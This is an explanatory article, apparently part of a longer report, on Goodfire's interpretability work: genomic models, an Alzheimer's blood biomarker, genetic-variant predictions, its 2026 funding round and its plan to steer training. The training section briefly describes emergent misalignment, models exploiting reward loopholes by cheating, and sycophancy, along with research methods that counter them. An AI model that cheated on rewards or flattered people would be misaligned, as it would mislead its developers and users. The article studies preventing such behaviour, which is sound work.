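Labelling features is harder for DNA than for English, because even experts can't read a stretch of DNA and see what it is about. Goodfire therefore compared the features with genomes in which biologists had already marked the known structures. Some features matched the parts of DNA that code for proteins. Others matched the boundaries between exons, the pieces of a gene that a cell keeps, and introns, the pieces it cuts out. Others matched DNA that viruses had left behind in bacteria. Some even matched the helices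 and sheets into which parts of a protein fold, although Evo 2 had been given only DNA. These helix and sheet features lined up with the protein structure that DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts for tufB, a gene in the bacterium *E. coli*.

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, a later study, supports the general approach. It found that autoencoder features from Evo 2 were more interpretable than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations. Still, recovering structures that biologists have already marked tests the method but doesn't add to biology. Steering Evo 2 to design new proteins had barely begun, and Goodfire wrote that it was considerably more complex than steering a language model.

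### The blood test and the model behind it

In an Alzheimer's study published on 28 January 2026, Goodfire and the London-based company Prima Mente tried to find something that biologists had not labelled.

When cells die, some of their DNA enters the blood as short pieces called cell-free DNA. The lengths of these pieces depend on how the DNA was packaged in the living cell, where it winds around clusters of protein to form units called nucleosomes. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 base pairs (letters of DNA) wrap around each protein core, and another protein holds about 20 more in place. This packaging protects the DNA from the enzymes that cut it up, so the most common length in blood is about 167 base pairs. Tumour DNA tends to come in shorter pieces, and cancer researchers have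 used this for years to look for early tumours. They call the study of such patterns fragmentomics.

Cell-free DNA also carries methylation, small chemical tags on one of the four letters. Different cell types have different patterns of tags, and disease can change those patterns.

Prima Mente built its model, Pleiades, to read both the letters and the tags. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes three sizes, the largest with 7 billion weights, trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token stood for a letter or the presence of a tag. The company first trained the model to predict the next token, then trained it further to reconstruct sequences. Some of the data was cell-free DNA, so it also included the points where real fragments begin and end.

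Prima Mente trained a second network to predict from Pleiades's outputs whether a person had Alzheimer's disease. It used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. The patients and the healthy controls were similar in age and sex. The company selected DNA fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant types of cell. The second network combined Pleiades's outputs for the fragments from each region into one list of numbers, then merged those lists into a single list for the whole person, which it used to make the prediction.

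Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the model's performance as comparable to that of the leading blood protein tests. The trade publication GEN reports an 89% "success rate" in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, and 97% when combined with protein tests, but doesn't explain what counts as a success. Prima Mente couldn't tell from either figure which of thousands of possible signals the prediction depended on, and it needed to know that before spending laboratory time on any of them.

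### How Goodfire traced the prediction to fragment length

Goodfire started with probes on the last layer of Pleiades, which supplies the second network's input. The probes could accurately recover a fragment's length and methylation, but less about where in the genome it came from. These results did not show whether the diagnosis depended on any of this information.

To find out, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and applied gradient attribution, which estimates a feature's influence from how quickly the prediction changes with the feature's value. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate because earlier work on Alzheimer's had focused on it.

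Goodfire then looked at how the model represents fragment length. When projected into three dimensions, the activations for fragments of increasing length formed a smooth U-shaped curve. Goodfire measured how sharply the curve bends at each point, on the theory that the model might represent some lengths more precisely than others, and found that 147 and 167 base pairs stood out. The evidence for 167 is a little muddled, because the results section describes the curvature there as a minimum while the discussion calls it a peak.

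The attribution result applies to one classifier, which had access only to the last layer. The classifier may have relied on length because it is easier to extract from that layer than other properties are, not because it is the most informative signal in a patient's blood. Goodfire therefore had to test whether length was useful without Pleiades.

Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the mean, the median and the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions, giving 2,478 candidate measurements per person. Differences in how blood samples are collected or sequenced can change fragment lengths across all regions, so for each person and measure, Goodfire ranked the regions from lowest to highest and used the ranks instead of the raw values.

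With 2,478 measurements and 81 people, some measurements will separate patients from controls by luck. To reduce this risk, Goodfire drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people, repeated the selection on each, and kept the 11 measurements that it selected at least 90 times. It combined these in a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The 11 measurements came from regions associated with both brain and immune cells, and measures of unusually short fragments were overrepresented among them.

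### Results in 25 other people

Goodfire describes the simple classifier's performance on the Oxford group as strong, but this is weak evidence because the classifier's measurements were chosen using data from the same people. A better test used 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the Oxford group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

For comparison, Goodfire applied the same selection process to methylation and to estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

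| Measurements used | AUROC on OPTIMA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Of the three, fragment length did best on its own, and the other two seemed to help only in combination with it. But the cohort was so small, and the intervals so wide, that the true AUROC for length could be barely above chance or close to perfect. If 12 of the 25 people were patients, for example, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by a twelfth, or about 0.08. A standard approximation suggests that with 250 people, half of them patients, the interval around 0.78 would narrow to about 0.72–0.84.

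The advantage over methylation is also uncertain, because the two intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.79. Goodfire built the methylation classifier itself, from summary statistics such as the average methylation in each region. Its score of 0.55 in 25 people is weak evidence against other ways of using methylation. Some groups, for example, have used it to pick out the small share of DNA that comes from neurons. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*, a 2025 review, describes one such study that identified every Alzheimer's patient in its sample. Researchers were still pursuing that approach in August 2026, when *Circulating neuron-derived cfDNA for blood-based detection of Alzheimer’s and other neurodegenerative conditions* appeared.

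Goodfire also tried its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease and got an AUROC of 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. It took this as evidence that the signal might be specific to Alzheimer's. That could be right, but a classifier that had failed to carry over to a new dataset would also score about 0.5. Testing Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients from the same clinics, with samples processed together, would separate the two explanations.

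### Whether it was a "major finding"

When Goodfire announced the $150 million round a week later, it called this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse engineering a large AI model. In its research post, the company was more careful, calling the study an early proof of concept and describing interpretability's contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning help in deciding which ideas to test first.

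At least one earlier study had linked fragment length to Alzheimer's. The 2025 review of Alzheimer's genetics cites a 2020 conference abstract by Santamaria and colleagues, "Liquid Biopsy Shows Differences in cfDNA Fragmentation Pattern between AD Patients and Controls". *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, another 2025 review, gives results from what seems to be the same study. Patients and healthy older people had similar total amounts of cell-free DNA, but the patients had significantly less at two typical lengths, about 166 and 500 base pairs. Both reviews came out months before Goodfire wrote in its post that earlier research had tied Alzheimer's to methylation "but not fragment length".

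A 2024 paper by Heuer, Hsu and colleagues, *Cell-free DNA fragmentation signatures for disease state prediction in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, reported shorter DNA fragments in two groups of patients with ALS, a related disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

Not every earlier study found a difference in Alzheimer's. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found no significant difference between their median fragment lengths, which were 167 and 165 base pairs. This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because the two studies measured different things. If every fragment in a patient's blood were 5 base pairs shorter, the median would fall by 5, but the order of the 354 regions would stay the same and so would the output of Goodfire's classifier. The classifier detects a change in which regions have the shorter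 fragments. That pattern seems to be new, but it is a narrower discovery than a "novel class" of Alzheimer's biomarkers.

The ranking also gives some protection against confounders. In healthy people, according to *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, the share of short fragments rises within half an hour of a meal and the trend reverses after two hours. Inflammation also affects cell-free DNA, as does the activity of the enzymes that break it down, which may decline with age. If one of these shifts every region equally, ranking removes the effect. But a change in the mix of dying cells could shorten the fragments in only some regions, as could a difference in how the clinic handled the samples, if some regions are more fragile. Matching the Oxford patients and controls by age and sex doesn't rule out differences in diet, medication or other illnesses. Goodfire itself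 says that fragment length may predict the disease only because it correlates with a confounder.

A practical test would also have to tell apart the conditions that alter fragment patterns. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis* (2026) examined 1,576 people and built a classifier that detects early liver disease from these patterns. An older person with memory problems may well have several conditions that alter them.

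The best outside support comes from a paper with a larger dataset, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*. It used light whole-genome sequencing in 1,446 people and reports that fragment patterns could detect Alzheimer's in an analysis of 645 of them. This makes it more plausible that the blood contains a real signal of this kind. However, the paper didn't test the 11 measurements or the way Goodfire combined them, so it doesn't replicate Goodfire's result.

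Goodfire wrote in January that validation in larger cohorts was underway. In *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page for prospective customers, it also describes the biomarkers as undergoing experimental validation and promises a publication. Prima Mente can collect more data through the clinical study of Pleiades it is running at 15 sites in the UK. Until someone applies the same 11 measurements to a few hundred new patients, it would be fairer to call the result a "promising lead" than a "major finding".

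Even so, the study is a reasonable example of what interpretability can contribute. Goodfire's researchers had expected to find methylation, but the model's features gave them a specific reason to look at fragment length and some idea of which lengths to measure. A researcher who knew the cancer literature could also have thought of testing fragment length without examining a model's internals.

### Genetic variants and the Mayo Clinic

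Later in 2026, Goodfire published a much larger project with the Mayo Clinic on a different medical problem. When doctors sequence the genome of a child with a suspected genetic disease, they find many places where the child's DNA differs from the standard human sequence. They look these variants up in ClinVar, a public database of about 4.2 million variants, but roughly 2 million of those are listed only as having uncertain significance.

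Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* returns to Evo 2, whose training data included no human genetic variation. The team ran the model on the standard sequence and on the sequence with the variant, then trained a probe on the difference between the activations to predict whether the variant causes disease.

Goodfire's probe uses covariances between features because averaging each feature's activations over a sequence, though simpler, loses information about which features occur together. For example, if two features are each active, with value 1, at half of the positions in a sequence, their averages are 0.5 whether they always coincide or never do. Their covariance, which measures whether they rise and fall together, is 0.25 if they always coincide and −0.25 if they never do.

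The probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants in ClinVar. It also reached 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although its training had included none. Some of that accuracy must come from easy cases, since a mutation that cuts a protein short is much more likely to be harmful than one that leaves the protein the same. But Goodfire reports that the probe also beat other methods when it compared variants of the same kind. The probe also worked on laboratory measurements of the effects of many mutations in four genes, including the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2. These measurements are a valuable check because they don't depend on the judgements recorded in ClinVar.

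The team then tried to explain the predictions. It trained more probes to detect known biological structures, such as the sites where a cell cuts introns out, and measured how much each variant changed the probes' output. A language model wrote an explanation for each variant from the resulting profile, the original prediction and information about the gene. On 154 well-documented variants, another automated judge gave these explanations an average of 3.8 out of 5, against 2.8 for explanations written without the profiles. Goodfire put the results for all 4.2 million variants on a free website, the Evo Variant Effect Explorer.

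The accuracy figures come from variants that experts could classify, and the 2 million uncertain ones are probably harder to classify. Goodfire calls its explanations hypotheses that need experiments and expert review. The method also can't discover a new kind of mechanism, because each probe detects something biologists have already named. To find new mechanisms, Goodfire suggests going back to sparse autoencoders, which it had used to find the fragment-length signal in Pleiades.

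## 5 February 2026: the $150 million round

Eight days after publishing the Alzheimer's study, Goodfire announced its third funding round, a Series B. It had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, less than ten months after the Series A. B Capital, a venture capital firm that manages more than $9 billion, led the round.

Goodfire's press release, published by Venture Capital Access Online as *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026), lists five other firms that had backed the company before: Wing Venture Capital, Lightspeed Venture Partners, Menlo Ventures, Juniper Ventures and South Park Commons. The new investors were DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Goodfire had also named B Capital among its Series A investors. Anthropic invested in the Series A too but is not named in the new list. That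 list ends with "and others", so Anthropic may still have taken part.

The three announced rounds, of $7 million, $50 million and $150 million, total $207 million, the same figure given in Startup Intros (2026), a database of start-up funding. Bloomberg put the total at $209 million, according to the headline in Ben's Bites' *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*. A small investment outside the announced rounds could account for the $2 million difference.

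### How much of the company the money bought

The $1.25 billion is a valuation of Goodfire, not an amount anyone paid for it. In a round like this, investors agree on a price for each new share, and the valuation is that price multiplied by a number of shares. The ambiguity is which shares are counted. A pre-money valuation counts only the shares that existed before the round, while a post-money valuation also counts the new ones and so includes the cash investors have just put in.

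Suppose, to have a number to work with, that Goodfire had 110 million shares before February. If $1.25 billion is the post-money figure, the old shares were worth $1.1 billion, or $10 each. The investors' $150 million then bought 15 million new shares out of a new total of 125 million. If $1.25 billion is the pre-money figure, each share cost about $11.36 and the same money bought only 13.2 million. The number of shares cancels out of the percentages:

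post-money: 150 / 1,250 = 12%

pre-money: 150 / (1,250 + 150) = 10.7%

These are the stakes that everyone who invested in the round bought between them. Returning investors also kept whatever they already owned.

The $1.25 billion valuation is probably post-money, though the evidence is thin. Neither Goodfire nor Pillsbury (2026), the law firm that represented it in the deal, said whether the figure was pre-money or post-money. Startup Intros calls it post-money, but rounds it to $1.3 billion and gives no source for the label. Work-Bench, an investment firm that had backed Goodfire in both earlier rounds, wrote that the new one was "bringing the company's valuation to $1.25B", which fits a figure that includes the new money.

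### What the money was for

According to the press release, the money would pay for research, the next version of Goodfire's main product, and more partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences. The product, called the "model design environment", is meant to let users find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour they want to change, and then retrain or alter only those parts. It is unclear how much of this existed in February. Goodfire wrote in its blog post that it had already built the environment and was using it with customers, but wrote in the press release that the funding would help to build it.

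Goodfire planned to spend the research budget on new interpretability methods and an attempt to "rethink training", which it calls intentional design. The company wrote that it was only beginning to put more effort into training.

Goodfire supported the plan with three results: its work on decomposing the insides of models, the Alzheimer's biomarkers, and an experiment that used interpretability during training to halve a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The third matters most for Goodfire's proposal to redesign training because it is the only one that involved changing how a model learns.

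Eric Ho told Bloomberg that the way the industry builds models is "quite reckless" and asked how anyone could rely on something they don't understand, according to PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI*.

The investors gave similar reasons. Yanda Erlich, the B Capital partner quoted in the press release, had been chief operating officer of Weights & Biases, whose software records what happens during training runs. Erlich said that thousands of machine learning teams using the software could track their experiments but couldn't understand why their models behaved as they did. That experience is relevant because those teams were paying customers with a version of the problem Goodfire wants to solve, but it doesn't show that they would pay for Goodfire's solution or that the solution works.

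Work-Bench put more weight on people. It had known Ho for more than eight years and had backed his previous company, RippleMatch. Menlo Ventures had also emphasised the founders when it led the Series A. Menlo's *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* credits Ho with taking RippleMatch past $10 million in annual recurring revenue. It also says that Goodfire was the first company to move from the Anthology Fund, which Menlo runs with Anthropic, to a full Series A, and that Anthropic had never invested directly in another company. None of these investors gave a figure for Goodfire's own sales.

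### A "neolab"

In the press release, Goodfire describes itself as one of the "neolabs", companies that look for breakthroughs in training that "scaling labs" such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have neglected. Kate Clark had already written about neolabs in a January report for the Wall Street Journal, which Low (2026) reposted under the title *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors*. Clark defined them as start-ups that put long-term research and new AI models ahead of immediate profits.

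Goodfire fits the label only in part, through its emphasis on research and McGrath's background at DeepMind. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, a survey by Radical Ventures, which invests in such companies, sorts them by the technique each one hopes will lead to general intelligence. The list includes models that predict how an environment will change, models that keep learning after training, and models that improve themselves, but not interpretability. Most neolabs try to build a better kind of model, whereas Goodfire mainly sells ways to understand and change models built by others.

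The label does help in judging the price. Clark gives the terms of several other rounds from the months around Goodfire's:

| Company | Date | Raised | Valuation | Raised ÷ valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion | 25% |
| Humans& | January 2026 | $480 million | $4.48 billion | 10.7% |
| Flapping Airplanes | January 2026 | $180 million | $1.5 billion | 12% |
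| Goodfire | February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | 12% |

The Humans& valuation is probably post-money, because it looks like a round $4 billion plus the $480 million raised. If Goodfire's valuation is also post-money, it sold about the same share of its equity as Humans& and Flapping Airplanes did.

Goodfire's valuation was not high by the standards of that winter. Investors valued Flapping Airplanes, which Menlo Ventures also backed, at $250 million more, although Goodfire had partners, a platform and a record of published research. Flapping Airplanes wanted to train models on less data. It had 11 employees, one of them an 18-year-old still at high school. Its co-founder Ben Spector, who was on leave from a doctorate at Stanford, had no idea for a product and no near-term plan to make money.

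Those standards were very generous, though. S&P Global (2026) counted 239 AI companies that had passed a valuation of $1 billion since the generative AI boom began. AI companies raised more than $200 billion in 2025, half of all technology funding, and Goodfire's round equals less than 0.1% of that total. S&P Global also found that nine of 14 companies that once led the field had stalled, judging by growth in valuation, which it called a crude benchmark. In a market like this, a high valuation mostly shows that investors were eager, and is weak evidence that a particular company's plan will work.

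### Where the profits could come from

Goodfire did not disclose its revenue or number of customers when it announced the round. It named the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Prima Mente as partners, without saying whether they pay or how much. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls Prima Mente one of the company's first customers. Goodfire also invited organisations that wanted "custom, interpretable, frontier models" to get in touch, and said it was taking on a few as "design partners". This suggests a handful of large contracts, with Goodfire's researchers doing much of the work, rather than a product that thousands of developers sign up for.

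The prices of other software companies allow a rough estimate of how much Goodfire would have to sell to support its $1.25 billion valuation. According to *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026), published by the venture capital firm NEA in June 2026, the most highly valued tenth of software companies trade at about 15 to 18 times their expected revenue for the next year, and the rest at about 3 to 6 times. Goodfire would therefore need annual revenue of roughly $70 million to $83 million at the higher multiples, or more than $200 million at the lower ones. At Ember's higher price of $1.90 per million tokens, customers would have had to process about 37 trillion tokens a year to bring in even $70 million.

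Investors don't need to think this outcome is likely. Suppose they give Goodfire a one-in-ten chance of success and expect to lose everything otherwise. They break even on average if success makes the company worth $12.5 billion, ignoring the years of waiting and any later rounds that shrink their share. Radical Ventures describes neolab investing in a similar way, saying that most of the companies will fail to reach the frontier but one that does may pay for all the others. Joshi and colleagues expect investors to wait five to seven years for any commercial signal. Both firms invest in neolabs, so they have an interest in making the long wait sound reasonable. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital was more sceptical in Clark's report. He said that "if you're incrementally better than alternatives, you don't matter", and predicted that the vast majority of neolabs would end up with something only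 slightly better than what already exists.

Several AI safety researchers suspected that Goodfire's route to a large payoff was to help the frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable models, use interpretability in training. They opposed this on safety grounds. One commenter on Neel Nanda's post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* could not see how investors expected Goodfire to make more than $1.2 billion in future profits without helping with frontier training, and so assumed that it would end up doing so by default.

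Nanda thought this would be a bad plan. In his view, the hard parts are getting a technique to run on a lab's own training systems and finding the exact recipe that suits its model, and Goodfire can do neither from outside. Goodfire might discover general principles and show that the idea works, and a lab might pay for those once. But the lab would have to build its own expertise to use them, and after that it could continue alone. He thought no lab would pay much more than it would cost to redo the research itself, which he put at $25 million at most and probably far less. He counted only about five possible customers.

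By his numbers, five labs would each pay $25 million once, for a total of $125 million. That is less than the $150 million Goodfire raised in this round alone.

The $25 million is a guess, however, and Nanda warned that he might be generalising too much from DeepMind. He leads an interpretability team there, so DeepMind needs to buy this kind of research less than most companies do. A lab without such a team would have to hire one, and Clark reports that the largest technology companies were offering individual AI experts more than $300 million. At those prices, $25 million looks like a low estimate of what catching up would cost. It is more convincing as the most a lab would pay for a method alone, particularly one that Goodfire has already published.

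Commenters also disputed how hard the engineering is. Nanda had argued that labs would find it a "massive pain" to add model internals to their training systems. When a commenter suggested using a probe's output as part of the reward, Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". Someone replied that the work would take a few days at most. If the engineering is easy, labs are more likely to want the technique but have less reason to pay an outside company such as Goodfire for it.

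Nanda would rather sell to companies that adapt open models, whose weights anyone can download. Compared with the frontier labs, these companies have less money and expertise but more specialised needs, and there are many more of them. Goodfire had some experience of this market, since Ember ran on Meta's open Llama models. Joshi and colleagues also give a reason to expect the market to grow. They argue that open models are catching up with closed ones, and that the best models now differ more in how they behave than in what they know. If that is right, more companies will start from an open model and want to change its behaviour, which is what Goodfire offers. But they can also do this with ordinary fine-tuning, so Goodfire would have to show that its methods are cheaper or more precise.

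The other possible source of profit was scientific discovery. Nanda agreed that it was hard to see where the profits would come from, but thought that a company able to find new scientific insights reliably could make a lot of money. Doing this reliably is difficult, and by February Goodfire had one candidate discovery, which it had tested in 25 people outside the original group. A diagnostic test based on it would still need years of clinical work, and Goodfire would presumably have to share any income with the company that built the model.

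Nanda also suggested that some investors may be willing to make speculative bets on "sexy things like interpretability" without much of a business plan. He said the version of Claude that was fixated on the Golden Gate Bridge had impressed a lot of them. However, he would have guessed that a Series B was too late for such bets.

He was fairly sure, from talking to people at Goodfire, that helping frontier labs was not its main plan. Someone in the thread replied that this was a relief and added, "We shall see who their customers end up being." Goodfire had not ruled such work out. It said in the funding announcement that it partners with teams building "high-stakes or frontier systems", and by November it was working inside OpenAI as one of the outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

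Investors can also make money if someone buys the company. Nanda had wondered whether Goodfire was hoping for an acquihire, a purchase made mainly to hire its staff. Radical Ventures considers this kind of sale the middle outcome for neolabs, between becoming a frontier lab and closing down, but warns that there are few natural buyers and that most of the large cloud companies already have a partner lab. However, in May 2026 the German software company SAP committed more than €1 billion to bring in Prior Labs, a specialist in models for tables of data, even though SAP already had an AI team. Later that year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its February valuation.

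## February 2026: the plan to steer training

Goodfire presented the hallucination experiment in its funding announcement as an early example of a much larger plan. Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist, set out that plan the same day in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

McGrath complains that developers build models by guess and check. They choose the data and the objective, train, run evaluations, change something and train again, hoping that the evaluations catch everything they care about. They never see what the model learned from a particular example. He borrows a distinction from control theory. An open-loop controller, like the timer on a toaster, follows a fixed plan whatever happens, while a closed-loop controller, like a thermostat, measures the result and adjusts as it goes. Training is mostly open-loop, and McGrath wants to close the loop by using interpretability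 to do the measuring.

This matters because a model can learn more from a text than the developer intended. A set of worked sums also has a tone, recurring phrases and accidental pairings of ideas, and the model can learn all of them. Some side effects are large. McGrath cites research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty code or bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in general. Developers try to dilute unwanted lessons with large and varied datasets, but they have to guess what those lessons are. In reinforcement learning they can't read the data beforehand, because the model produces it during training.

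Under intentional design, software would work out which of the model's concepts each training example would change, and training would apply only the wanted changes. No person could make that decision for millions of examples, so a language model would choose the changes, following a user's comments or a written constitution. McGrath expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, when the model already has well-formed features to find and name.

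### Maths in pirate speech

McGrath's example is a text that does basic maths in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two, Goodfire takes the features of a sparse autoencoder and computes for each one

attribution = average over tokens of a × (d · g)

where a is the feature's activation on a token, d is its direction, and g is the gradient of the loss in the residual stream at that token. The inner product d · g is the same thing as a dot product.

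Suppose the text has two tokens, on which a pirate-speech feature has activations of 2 and 1, and the inner products are −0.3 and −0.1. Then

attribution = (2 × −0.3 + 1 × −0.1) / 2 = −0.35

Since the gradient points towards higher loss, a negative attribution means that training on this text would tend to strengthen pirate speech, while a positive one would mean that training tends to weaken it. The attribution's size indicates roughly how much a small change in the feature would affect the loss. If g is the gradient of the text's total loss, making the feature 10% stronger on both tokens would change that loss by about 0.1 × (−0.6 − 0.1), or −0.07.

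Goodfire found that training on the pirate text would also strengthen features that have little to do with maths or pirates, labelled "transitional phrases beginning with So" and "encouraging and positive language".

McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky", and the formula shows some of the reasons. A feature that is inactive on a text gets an attribution of zero, even if training on the text would switch it on. If a feature contributes −0.6 on one token and +0.6 on another, the two cancel and the feature seems unaffected. The attribution also shows which change in activations would help, but training changes weights, so it is only a rough guide to how the update will change the activations.

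Still, a language model can use a labelled list of this kind to find the features that match a user's complaint, such as "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate". McGrath thinks this would let training use much more of the information in an expert's comments than it does now, when it reduces them to a score or a choice between two answers. He concedes that there are easier ways to remove pirate speech. A developer could write the same solutions in ordinary English, or use preference tuning on pairs of pirate and non-pirate answers. But working from the gradient would need no extra data and would allow a different choice for every example.

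### Why deleting the pirate direction fails

The list shows what training is about to change, but it doesn't provide a way to accept only part of it. The obvious approach is to remove the pirate component from the gradient on its way back through the network. If d has length 1, the new gradient is

g′ = g − (d · g) d

which has nothing left along d, so the earlier layers get no signal to produce more of it. McGrath said in a March interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, that this works very poorly. Components that support pirate speech exist all over the model, and if a developer removes the direction halfway through, training strengthens one of the later ones.

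A toy calculation shows the problem. Let the model's tendency to pirate speech be p = early + late, where the two terms are the contributions of an early layer and a late layer. Both start at 0. Fitting the training text requires p = 1, and the loss is (1 − p)². The gradient for each contribution is −2(1 − p), so training raises them together until each reaches 0.5. If the developer blocks the early layer's updates, the late layer's contribution rises to 1, and the model ends up with the same tendency to pirate speech as it would have without the block. Blocking the late layer as well would work here, but a large network has many more layers and directions to block.

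McGrath calls this kind of intervention "fighting backprop". Backprop, or backpropagation, computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss. The alternative is to change the conditions of training so that the unwanted behaviour no longer lowers the loss, and then let training run as usual.

In the toy example, the developer could add 1 to p from outside during training. Now p = 1 + early + late, so the loss is zero from the start and neither layer changes. When the developer removes the 1 after training, p is 0. If the developer added only 0.5, the model would still learn half the pirate speech. Adding 1.5 would make training push the layers' total down to −0.5, so training on a text full of pirate speech would leave the model less inclined to it than before. McGrath raises the possibility of this kind of reversal in his essay.

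Inoculation prompting does something similar by changing the model's instructions. Suppose a training environment has loopholes that earn a high reward, and the model is likely to exploit them. If its instructions forbid cheating, rewarding it for cheating also rewards it for ignoring instructions. The developer instead tells the model that cheating is fine this time, so it can cheat without disobeying, and training is less likely to teach it to cheat in general. The developer removes the prompt after training. McGrath admires the technique but told The Cognitive Revolution that it is still open-loop control, because the same prompt goes in front of every example, including those that have nothing to do with cheating.

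This is harder in a real model than in the toy example. The added 1 affects only pirate speech, but a direction in a real model might also encode some arithmetic, and then the model would learn less arithmetic too.

### Four methods Goodfire built on

McGrath's essay names four methods that inspired Goodfire's work, all developed elsewhere. Preventative steering is the closest to the toy. It uses a persona vector, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the difference between a model's mean activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Researchers can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait. To keep a model from becoming a flatterer, for example, they push it towards flattery during fine-tuning by adding the vector, so that the model doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data. They stop adding the vector afterwards.

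Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, removes the concept from the activations during training:

x′ = x − (d · x) d

This resembles deleting the direction from the gradient, but it also changes the activations that the later layers receive when the model produces its answer. Neel Nanda, one of CAFT's inventors, explains in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* when he expects such an intervention to work. He argues that gradient descent generally finds the solution that is easiest to learn. If the model can only do well by getting around the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. But if the data also allow another solution that the developer is happy with, getting around the intervention only has to be harder than learning that solution. Nanda writes that in the CAFT experiments this "seems to somewhat work".

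By that reasoning, CAFT is well suited to data where a bad shortcut and the right rule give the same answers. It is poorly suited to the pirate text because no model can predict a pirate's words without predicting pirate speech.

Gradient routing lets a developer control where in a network a model learns things, without limiting what it learns. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues multiply the gradient in chosen parts of the network by a mask that depends on the training example and usually consists of ones and zeros. The network computes its outputs as usual, and only the updates change. A developer can use this to concentrate a dangerous skill in a known set of neurons and then delete them.

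Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed the updates for just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", into 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a collection of hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. A short round of training on ordinary pages reversed much of the increase. The researchers then retrained the model on two of the biology texts to see whether the deleted knowledge would quickly return. At the lowest point in that retraining, the loss on biology was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 on ordinary pages.

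The gap is modest. A rise of 0.182 means that the model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability than before, on a geometric average, so it retains a good deal of its virology knowledge. The rise was almost as big (0.171) when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement. They call this effect absorption. Once the chosen neurons handle the labelled tokens, they also help predict related text that nobody labelled, so the rest of the network learns less of it. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, routing therefore removed knowledge of forests and trees better than filtering the data did whenever some of the relevant stories had no label. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and when all the relevant stories were labelled, filtering held up better against retraining.

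Patterning works on the training data, by changing how much each example counts. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start by estimating how a model's internal properties respond when an example gets slightly more weight:

change in properties = χ × change in weights on the data

χ is a table with a row for each property and a column for each example. To produce a chosen change inside the model, they solve the equation backwards for the smallest reweighting that would cause it.

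They tested this on small transformers that learn to recognise properly nested brackets, such as (()()). The training data left out strings like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Its accuracy on the left-out strings shows which rule it learned, with a score near 1 for nesting and near 0 for counting.

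The theory behind patterning predicts that training will favour the simpler of two solutions that fit the data equally well. A solution is simple in this sense if many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, which is close to what "flat" meant in Goodfire's work on memorised text. Wang and Murfet looked for the kinds of string that affected the simplicity of one solution much more than the other's, and added more of them. Both rules reject all the added strings, so the strings gave no direct evidence for either.

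| Training data | Mean accuracy on left-out strings, 100 models each |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

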